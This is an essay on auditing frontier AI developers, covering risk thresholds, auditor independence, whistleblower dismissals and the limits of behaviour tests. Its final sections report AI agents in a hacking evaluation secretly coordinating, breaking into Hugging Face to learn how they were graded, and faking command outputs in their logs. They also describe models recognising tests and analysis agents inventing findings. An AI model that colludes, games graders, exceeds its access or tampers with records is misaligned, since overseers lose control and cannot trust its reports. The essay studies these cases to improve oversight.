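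Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated version of this threshold among the changes since its previous report. The company may have had good reasons for the update, but when a company rewrites a criterion and then reports that the criterion has not been met, an auditor should also give the result under the old wording.

The evidence had also weakened. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observes that Anthropic kept the risk at "low" with noticeably less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top to be told apart. In the spring, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that the February edition of the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

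The two disagreed about this threshold in November, when METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed it. They could still agree that catastrophic risk was low, because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed while the risk is still low.

Most of the disagreement is about how to read the threshold's wording. Brinsa reports that METR took figures from the private version of the report and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup. If the threshold means "our best estimate is at least 2", 1.97 falls just short. If it means "we can no longer rule out 2", Anthropic had crossed it, since it called a factor above 2 plausible in its private report. The second reading makes more sense for an early warning, because a false alarm leads to some unnecessary security, while a missed one leaves a dangerous model poorly guarded.

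The wording also leaves unclear which causes of a speedup count. METR later estimated that in October benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times their old rate, and that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the speedup. If only AI's contribution counts, a simple calculation gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. If everything counts, the figure is 1.9, and new staff and better ideas would help trigger a warning about AI.

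"Progress" is also hard to measure. In informal polls reported by The Indian Express, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR's estimate for the models' rate of improvement was only around 2. On benchmarks alone, METR found that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress in a year as in the previous two (quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), which nearly matches the wording of the threshold. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as concluding from the report that Anthropic had already crossed it. But when METR varied its assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so this method can't settle whether the rate is above or below 2.

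A better criterion would name the measure, the period, the causes that count and the probability that triggers it. For example, Anthropic might treat the threshold as crossed once there is a 25 percent chance that its benchmark scores have risen at twice their 2024 rate for six months, from any cause. People could then argue about whether 25 percent is right before the results come in.

### Work that nobody measures

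Even a precise threshold on a valid test can do damage if the test covers only part of the job. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Suppose an agent divides a day between two tasks and has no preference between them. If one task pays more per hour, the agent will spend the whole day on it. A principal who needs both must therefore pay the same rate for each. But if the principal can't measure the second task, the rate for it is zero, so the rate for the first must be zero too. The best contract may then be a flat wage, provided the agent will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

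A principal may do better to ignore even a perfectly accurate measure of one of two tasks, because rewarding that task ruins performance on the other. This goes further than the usual complaint that people game targets.

Suppose a developer's safety team has 100 working days. It spends m of them improving results on tests the auditor will check, and u of them looking for dangers that no test covers. Suppose also that the public's protection is √(m × u), so neither kind of work is much use without the other.

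| Days on audited tests (m) | Days on other dangers (u) | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 20 | 40 |
| 90 | 10 | 30 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

An auditor who looks only at the tests will report steady improvement from the top of the table to the bottom.

The example depends on the 100 days being fixed. If the audit made the company add 50 days of testing and leave the other work alone, protection would rise to √(100 × 50), or about 71. Which of these happens is an empirical question, and the field experiments had mixed results. The officials in Java seem to have shifted their misconduct into hiring, while the teachers in Rajasthan kept up their teaching.

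Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving the measurable task and the hard-to-measure one to different people, so that a reward for the measurable task can't pull anyone away from the other. A developer could assign one team to the audited tests and another to everything else, giving the second team its own budget and no score to improve. The auditor would then need to report whether the second team had kept its people.

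### Testing a standard before relying on it

Trying out a standard before making it a requirement would reveal several of these faults. The easiest trial is to give the same evidence to several auditors who can't consult each other. The evidence should include awkward cases, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating or a speedup of 1.97. If half the auditors pass the company and half fail it, the criteria are too vague, even if they sound sensible.

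Audit results also have to predict something that matters, because auditors could all agree while applying the same invalid test. Catastrophes are too rare to check predictions against, and there are too few frontier developers for a comparison between companies to prove much. But developers deploy many models in many ways, and they record lesser incidents, such as an agent deleting files or getting around a restriction. If systems that score well on a standard's tests have as many of these incidents per thousand hours of work as systems that score badly, the tests aren't measuring the risk of such incidents.

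The remaining test is whether the standard can be gamed. A capable team is paid to get a system with a serious known fault past the standard without fixing the fault. How long they take and how much they have to falsify would give legislators a fair idea of how far to trust a pass. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably do badly as a safety test for models, because it is meant for organisations. A bad result would be a reason for a government not to accept the certificate in place of an audit of the models.

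## Whether an auditor can be independent of the company it audits

Even an auditor with a clear standard may apply it leniently if strictness would be costly. A company can influence its auditor in several ways, and an auditor that has escaped one of them may still be exposed to the others:

- **Choice.** A company that picks its own auditor can pass over the strict ones. Nobody has to lie for this to work, because honest auditors differ in what they consider serious.
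- **Payment.** An accounting firm with hundreds of clients can afford to lose one. There are only about five frontier developers, so an assessor that specialises in them might get a third of its income from one company.
- **Scope.** The company can keep the auditor away from questions it expects to fail.
- **Access.** An auditor that charges nothing still needs the company to let it back in next year.
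- **Jobs.** An individual assessor may hope to work for the company later, probably for much more money.

The deterrence condition has a counterpart for auditors. Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault. Let V be the value of the fees, access or jobs that the company controls, and q the amount by which a bad report raises the chance of losing them. Let r be the chance that somebody later exposes a false clean report, and L what the auditor would then lose. An auditor who cares only about gains and losses will report the fault when

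r × L ≥ q × V

If V is $2 million and q is 0.5, honesty costs the auditor $1 million. L then has to be at least $5 million if r is 0.2, and at least $50 million if r is 0.02. Most AI assessors probably couldn't pay $50 million.

Even honest auditors can be biased without knowing it. In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997), Max Bazerman and two co-authors argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try.

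### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether changing an auditor's incentives changes what the auditor reports (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories have had to submit a yearly outside audit since 1996. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's smoke and waste water, and sends the results to the regulator.

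The system's rules included decent safeguards. The regulator certified every audit team, recertified it every two years and could decertify an auditor for false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant hired and paid its own auditor, and the average fee was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

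The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for the audits of 2009 and 2010.

| | Usual system (240 plants) | Reformed system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee for an audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees on average |
| Checks on the readings | None that auditors knew of | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent, unannounced |
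| Reward for accuracy | None | In 2010, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The repeat measurements, or backchecks, covered the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Late in 2010 the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the usual system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty in the two groups.

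Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the backchecks found that only 41 percent did. Auditors reported readings just under the limit, where they look compliant without looking suspiciously good, for 73 percent of plants. Only 19 percent of the backchecks fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

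Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. The improvement therefore can't be due only to better auditors joining the reformed system. This result also counts against the strongest reading of Bazerman's argument, since these auditors could report much more honestly when they had an incentive to.

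Pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations at the plants in the reformed system. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator reserving severe penalties mostly for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50 percent. Plants apparently cleaned up when an honest report would have exposed them to a severe penalty. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. With the most extreme readings capped, the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

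The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of 2010, just when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The researchers also argue that the reforms depend on each other. If auditors aren't randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency still brings them work, however often they are checked, and a better-paid auditor who isn't checked can take the money and still skip the readings.

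### What carries over to AI

Someone other than the developer could choose and pay an AI auditor, but random assignment would be harder than it was in Gujarat. The experiment there had 42 audit firms in its first year, and measuring waste water is similar work at every textile plant. A random draw among three or four AI assessors might send a specialist in biological weapons to examine a company's computer security. Learning how a developer works also takes months. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such settings, which gives them time to learn but also to become friendly with the company.

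The backchecks are the hardest part to copy. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment, but an AI developer may have changed its model by then. Much of an AI audit is also judgement, so two competent teams could read the same evidence about whether a model speeds up research and honestly disagree. A second team could at least repeat the tests if the developer had to keep a copy of the model and the auditor had to keep its records. That would catch an auditor who never ran a test or who reported only the good results.

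An oversight body could also plant faults instead of using backchecks. Duflo and colleagues cite Rahman (2012), who argues on theoretical grounds for a contract in which the principal secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports the change. The oversight body would know the right answer, as the engineering colleges did, and could base part of the auditor's fee on whether the auditor found the fault.

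Gujarat also had a regulator that could close a factory. If AI auditors became equally honest but nobody acted on their reports, the Gujarat results would give little reason to expect safer models.

### Accountants and credit-rating agencies

Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit in 2000 and about $27 million for consulting and other services. An auditor who refused to approve the accounts would have risked losing both fees.

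The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 reduced several of these dependencies. It bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and it makes a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over to another partner after five years. A firm also cannot audit a company if the company's finance chief worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline auditors. But companies still pay the firms that audit them. Congress did not adopt a proposal to make companies change audit firms regularly, though three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported it.

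The inspections seem to have improved audits. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compares foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't because their governments kept its inspectors out. The auditors it could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. They weren't randomly chosen, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, but it supports the same conclusion.

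Many audits were still poor, though. In 46 percent of the audits it reviewed in 2023, the board found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board selects riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Auditors have also cheated on inspections. Between 2015 and 2017, people at the accounting firm KPMG obtained secret lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, partly from a board employee who wanted a job at KPMG. Gujarat's backchecks would have been much less useful if auditors had known in advance which plants would be checked.

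Credit ratings offer a cleaner test of whether it matters who pays. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while S&P charged investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). Moody's gave higher ratings while it alone charged issuers, and the difference disappeared after S&P began charging them too. S&P raised its ratings mainly for bonds where it could expect larger fees or where the issuer was weaker. Duflo and colleagues mention a later comparison with a similar result, in which the gap between the ratings of an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one widened when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

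Reformers mostly left that arrangement in place. A 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general made issuers pay agencies in advance, so that an agency's fee would depend less on a favourable result. In 2010, the Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to certain complex securities, but the final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, only required a study of the idea. The Act also made agencies easier to punish. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang found in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015) that agencies then gave lower ratings and more false warnings, without becoming more accurate. A heavy penalty for missing a fault can push an auditor to criticise every company, so that its criticism no longer deters bad conduct. Gujarat's bonus avoided this problem because it depended on how closely auditors' readings matched the backchecks, so errors in either direction reduced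 it.

### How AI assessors earn their living

METR does not accept payment for assessing risks from frontier AI, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens. It relies on donations. The Greek business site Newmoney reports that METR recently secured pledges of about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in funding for all of 2024.

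A developer therefore can't bankrupt METR by cancelling a contract, but METR would struggle to study frontier models from the outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI with accepting assessors when nobody was forcing it to. Nobody can force it to renew their access either. METR has published findings that its hosts can't have welcomed, such as its criticism of Anthropic's public risk report. This is decent evidence of independence, although readers can't tell whether an assessor softened other criticisms.

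An auditor can also depend on its donors. METR's donors presumably worry about AI risk, and might give less if it kept reporting that the risk was small. That would bias an assessor towards alarm, and this bias doesn't reliably cancel out the other pressures.

Other assessors depend on customers or investors. Anthropic is paying Faculty to test its safeguards because it considers the work urgent. Faculty's owner, Accenture, has reasons to want good relations with AI developers, whatever Faculty earns from the tests. Vals AI, which measures how well models do specialised work, raised $40 million in August from investors who will expect a return. According to Newmoney, Kevin Werbach, who runs an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania, described a wider worry that evaluators have far fewer resources than the developers they examine and may fear losing future work if they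 report negative findings.

Anthropic has itself proposed that shared funds or governments pay for independent assessment in the long run. That would be an improvement, but an auditor's other forms of dependence on the company may be harder to remove than the financial one.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | Stops a company from withholding payment | The company may still choose the auditor and control its access |
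| Random assignment | Lets a strict auditor keep getting work | Few assessors can do the job |
| Cooling-off period | Delays a job offer from the company | Discourages experts from becoming auditors |
| Accreditation | Gives the auditor a licence to lose | Means little unless somebody checks the work |
| Insurer as payer | Gives the payer a reason to want faults found | The insurer's losses stop at the policy limit |
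| Government as payer | Frees the auditor from the company's money | Ministers may want a particular answer |

Accreditation has the most political support. Fathom, the non-profit behind the proposal to license private verifiers, argues that government oversight would keep verifiers from depending on developers and approving their systems without properly checking them. OpenAI backed this approach in September. But every auditor in the Gujarat study had official certification, including those who made up readings. The FRONTIER Act bill could recreate the system that failed there unless its licensing body also checks the verifiers' work or assigns them to clients.

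An insurer is a good candidate to pay for audits because it loses money if an auditor misses a fault, but the policy limits how much it can lose. If an insurer sells a developer a policy worth up to $1 billion, it loses no more from a disaster that does $100 billion of damage than from one that does $1 billion. It will therefore tend to pay for audits aimed at moderate, frequent losses.

Cooling-off periods address the temptation to go easy on a company that might later offer the auditor a job. The protocols OpenAI published in November for its four assessors include them, along with disclosure of conflicts of interest. Cooling-off periods have a drawback in a field this small, because someone who understands how developers train models has usually worked for one or could easily do so. A one-year wait seems reasonable for an assessor who led an audit, but a long ban on everyone involved might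 leave the developers with most of the talent.

The most promising combination is probably pooled fees, assignment by an outside body from a short list of qualified teams, and repeat audits of a random sample. It needn't be expensive. If each of the White House Accord's six signatories had one $1 million audit a year, and a second team repeated one audit in five on average, the total would be about $7.2 million a year. The outside body would have to control the pool, because if the developers ran it together, the auditor would have a reason to please all six. It would also need the power to require access, since an assigned auditor can't do its work if the company withholds access.

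### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor with no financial ties to a company still depends on the people who work there. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry.

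The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In September, a news site had published details of a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that supposedly made the model's reasoning harder to read. OpenAI began a leak inquiry and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Security staff found that some of them had used disappearing Signal messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher whom METR had hired to help analyse the attack. OpenAI suspected Greenblatt of the leak, but he denies it.

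OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it added that its investigation had found more than the researchers described in their public letter, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. The company has not published the details.

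The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email, though she had asked it nearly a year earlier to remove her access. She had opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

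Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company is entitled to investigate a leak, and disappearing messages make that harder, although Korbak calls them a basic security practice. The researchers had also been pressing OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable, which gives them grounds to suspect OpenAI's motive but doesn't prove it. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to break with METR, but it signed an agreement with METR six weeks later.

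Whoever is right, the firings affect other employees, who know that three colleagues who dealt with outsiders lost their jobs but not exactly which rule they broke. Wang said she worried that staff "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on" (The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*). Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were already afraid to talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, but one would expect the reaction he describes.

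Auditors need to talk to staff because staff know about problems that no document records clearly. On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of Congress wrote to OpenAI about the dismissals. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that their letter cites a New York Times account of two employees who warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast. An auditor who met either employee that week could have learned of the weakness before it did any damage.

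Fear can remove this advantage quickly. Suppose four employees know about a fault, and each has a 25 percent chance of mentioning it to an auditor. The auditor will hear about it with probability 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68 percent. If fear reduces each person's chance to 5 percent, the figure falls to about 19 percent. (This assumes that the four decide independently.)

The researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. Such rules would also protect the company, which could then point to the one somebody broke. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, notes that OpenAI would say it supports open discussion whether or not it meant it, and treats clear and good rules as an early test. The rules should let staff answer an assigned auditor's questions without asking a manager first, and name the channel to use. The law could help too.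 California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to colleagues with power to investigate, but it does not cover reports to private auditors.

### What would settle the question

A direct test would give many qualified assessors the same evidence, with several faults planted in it. Half would learn that the company would read their reports and choose one of them for a well-paid contract. The other half would learn that an outside body would assign the contract at random. If both groups reported the faults equally often and judged them equally serious, letting companies choose and pay their auditors would look much less dangerous than it did in Gujarat. The contract would have to be real, because assessors with nothing at stake would find it easy to be honest.

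Developers could provide useful evidence sooner by having paid and unpaid assessors test the same thing. For example, Anthropic could ask Faculty, which it pays, and a government institute, which it doesn't, to attack the same safeguard with the same access and time. One comparison would show little because the teams differ in skill, but milder findings from the paid team on twenty safeguards would be hard to dismiss.

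A public record of audit contracts would help discourage developers from shopping around for lenient auditors. It would list which auditors each developer approached, which were willing to do the work, which were hired, and which were not invited back. People could reasonably put more trust in audits that developers pay for if the record showed developers rehiring auditors after harsh reports. If harsh auditors tended not to be rehired, a clean report from those who remained would deserve little weight.

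## Where behaviour audits cannot replace ongoing monitoring

A behaviour audit runs a limited number of tests, and people then use the system millions of times in ways the auditor never tried. This is true even when the auditor is honest and independent. A failure may be too rare to appear in the tests, the developer may change the system afterwards, or a customer may use it in a setting where it works badly. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Ongoing monitoring catches some of these problems, but it has its own limitations.

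### What a clean test proves

An auditor who sees no failures in 10,000 independent trials can say with 95 percent confidence that the system fails no more than about 3 times in 10,000. If the system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.0003. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper bound after n trials without a failure is about 3/n.

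| Clean trials | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate | Daily failures this allows at 100 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, or zero, but the clean result can't show that. Thirty thousand failures a day would be a nuisance if the answers were rude, but a disaster if they helped people planning attacks.

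The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand rewordings of the same 50 questions provide much less evidence than 10,000 different questions. Auditors also tend to choose unusual questions on purpose. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI research paper observes that most pre-release tests use handwritten, synthetic or deliberately tricky questions, so their failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and their team propose "Deployment Simulation", which draws its tests from real, anonymised conversations with an earlier model. This should give better estimates of how often common failures occur, but it can't help much with very rare ones. Conversations with an old model also won't include tasks that people start attempting only when a new model can do them.

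Tricky questions are still better for finding out whether a failure exists. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported that simulated high-stakes situations are likely to catch behaviour that is less likely to appear in ordinary testing with real users. An auditor who finds a failure this way has good evidence that it can happen, but not of how often it will.

### How long a finding lasts

If a developer replaces its system every seven weeks, an annual audit describes the running system for at most about seven weeks of the year, or 13 percent of the time, and only if the auditor reports on the day of release. If the audit takes six weeks, the report is current for one week. Auditing every version would require seven or eight audits a year and cost over $2 million, even at the lowest estimate for AAL-1, the most basic assurance level.

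METR's Frontier Risk Report contains a good example of a finding that may not hold for long. METR judged that in February and March 2026, AI agents could not have made unauthorised operations very hard to stop, but it expected this to change substantially within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year.

Brundage and colleagues want every audit conclusion to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of these changes materially, the certificate would lapse or be downgraded until someone reviews the change. Aviation has a similar rule, under which an organisation must apply to amend its approval if it changes in a way that no longer meets the requirements.

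Deciding which changes are material is difficult because AI has no agreed threshold. A developer may adjust a model's standing instructions (its system prompt) every few days. If each adjustment cancelled the certificate, nobody could rely on it for long. But a rule that counted only new models would miss other changes that can greatly alter behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to break into computer infrastructure during one kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the system prompt and surrounding software from its ChatGPT product. Removing them could presumably raise it just as much, without any change to the model.

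A workable compromise might be to rerun a short, fixed set of tests after every change and reopen the audit if the results move by more than an agreed amount. The developer could do this automatically. It would catch only the changes in behaviour that the tests measure, so occasional full audits would still be needed.

### The sepsis model that failed in Michigan

A system that has not changed can also fail when it is used in a new setting. Epic, which makes record-keeping software for hospitals, sold American hospitals a model that estimated patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that the model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a standard measure, the probability that it ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

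Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model scored 0.63. At the threshold they used, it missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis and raised an alert for 18 percent of stays. About 12 percent of those alerts were correct.

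A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), suggests part of the reason. Fahad Kamran and colleagues looked only at predictions the model had made before doctors ordered a blood culture, a test for suspected serious infection. On those predictions, the model scored 0.53. It seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors were already worried, so it looked accurate in old records but was of little use as a warning.

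Hospitals can find such problems by checking a model on their own patients, but many don't. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey and found that about 65 percent of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61 percent had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and 44 percent had evaluated them for bias. The share that keeps monitoring its models is probably smaller, because the hospitals reported on their own practices and a single evaluation isn't ongoing monitoring.

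Monitoring a medical model is also hard because the records can count a correct alert as a mistake. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the records show a false alarm. A model could therefore seem to get worse because doctors act on its good advice. Hospitals can have specialists review a sample of cases, but that is slow and the specialists won't always agree.

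### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by showing models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. On a scale like the one used for the sepsis model, the best AI model scored 0.83 at telling them apart, against 0.92 for people. A later model, GPT-5.5, showed signs of recognising Apollo Research's alignment test in about half of one set of runs.

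Recognising a test is not misconduct, but it weakens a clean result, because a model with a bad tendency might suppress it whenever it suspects a test. If an auditor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has such a tendency, and the test would reveal it 90 percent of the time in a model that suspected nothing, a clean result from an unsuspecting model should lower the estimate to about 2 percent. If the model would recognise the test half the time and behave well whenever it did, the estimate should fall only to about 12 percent. If it would recognise the test 95 percent of the time, the estimate should barely move, to about 19 percent.

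Running more tests of the same kind may not help, because the same clue may reveal to the model that each one is a test. More realistic tests help, and so does reading the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. Monitoring real work avoids part of the problem, since the situation has no artificial details for the model to notice. A model might still behave better because it expects someone to check its work, but that would not harm the public as long as the checking continued.

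Awareness of being tested can also make behaviour worse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July knew they were taking a test, and much of what they did was meant to fool a grader.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The attack happened while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without access to the internet. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). An unreleased research model accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

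Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. But they believed that a grader would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. In fact, OpenAI's version of the exercise had no such check.

OpenAI built a test for a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym only after the incident. Ordinary tests would probably have missed this behaviour, because it depended on several conditions at once. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed with each other. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join in. Many agents also had to be running at the same time, so an auditor who tested one agent at a time could not have seen them cooperate.

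OpenAI had another failure of this kind in the same summer. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, started monitoring whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. This is the company's own account, but companies don't usually gain by admitting that their tests missed something.

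Monitoring did pick up signs of trouble before the attack on Hugging Face. The table follows the technical report from OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | The observation's significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July alert |
| 27 June | Suspicious scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
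| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of a shared software service | Took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity | Stopped the runs, and on 20 July linked them to Hugging Face |

The main break-in happened between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's monitoring as inadequate because it failed to alert the researchers running the tests.

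OpenAI already had a better tool: automated monitors that read models' written reasoning. It used them during many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI used hindsight from the incident to improve its monitoring methods, and no outsider has confirmed the claim. Staff would also have had to act on the page, and in June they investigated an alert and let the run continue.

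### Six days with the records

After the incident, OpenAI shut down and locked away the research model that was mainly responsible. The outside investigators could not query the model, so they could not audit its behaviour and had to rely on the records.

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit at the end of July for the three investigators from METR and Redwood Research. It then invited them back twice in August, when they had questions about the data and gaps to fill. The investigators received over 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

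The team did not receive most of the transcripts until its third visit. Before then, it had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete the larger set was, the team chose 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the action that produced it. It concluded that it had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant message-board activity, though many had small gaps. An auditor could use the same check on any company that hands over a selection of its records.

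The team used the records to work out which agent started the message board, how hundreds of others divided the work, and why many of them joined the attack. OpenAI separately reviewed records of millions of earlier runs and found that cheating and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had become more common during training that contributed to the research model. Evidence of the problem had therefore existed before July, but nobody had looked for it in this way.

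The agents had also tried to falsify the records. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts more than 96 transcripts, over 7 percent of the set, in which an agent made a command appear to do something it did not do. All of these were small experiments that were easy to spot. The investigators found no successful large-scale tampering but could not rule it out. A developer should keep its logs where the systems it monitors cannot change them.

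The team's greatest difficulty was the amount of text. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if they averaged only one million each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 30 working years to finish them. The team therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

Those AI agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the team could only spot-check. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and one did not make clear that an action was plainly deceptive. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the model lied to them. They think a reasonable person with enough time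 would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation in six days without AI.

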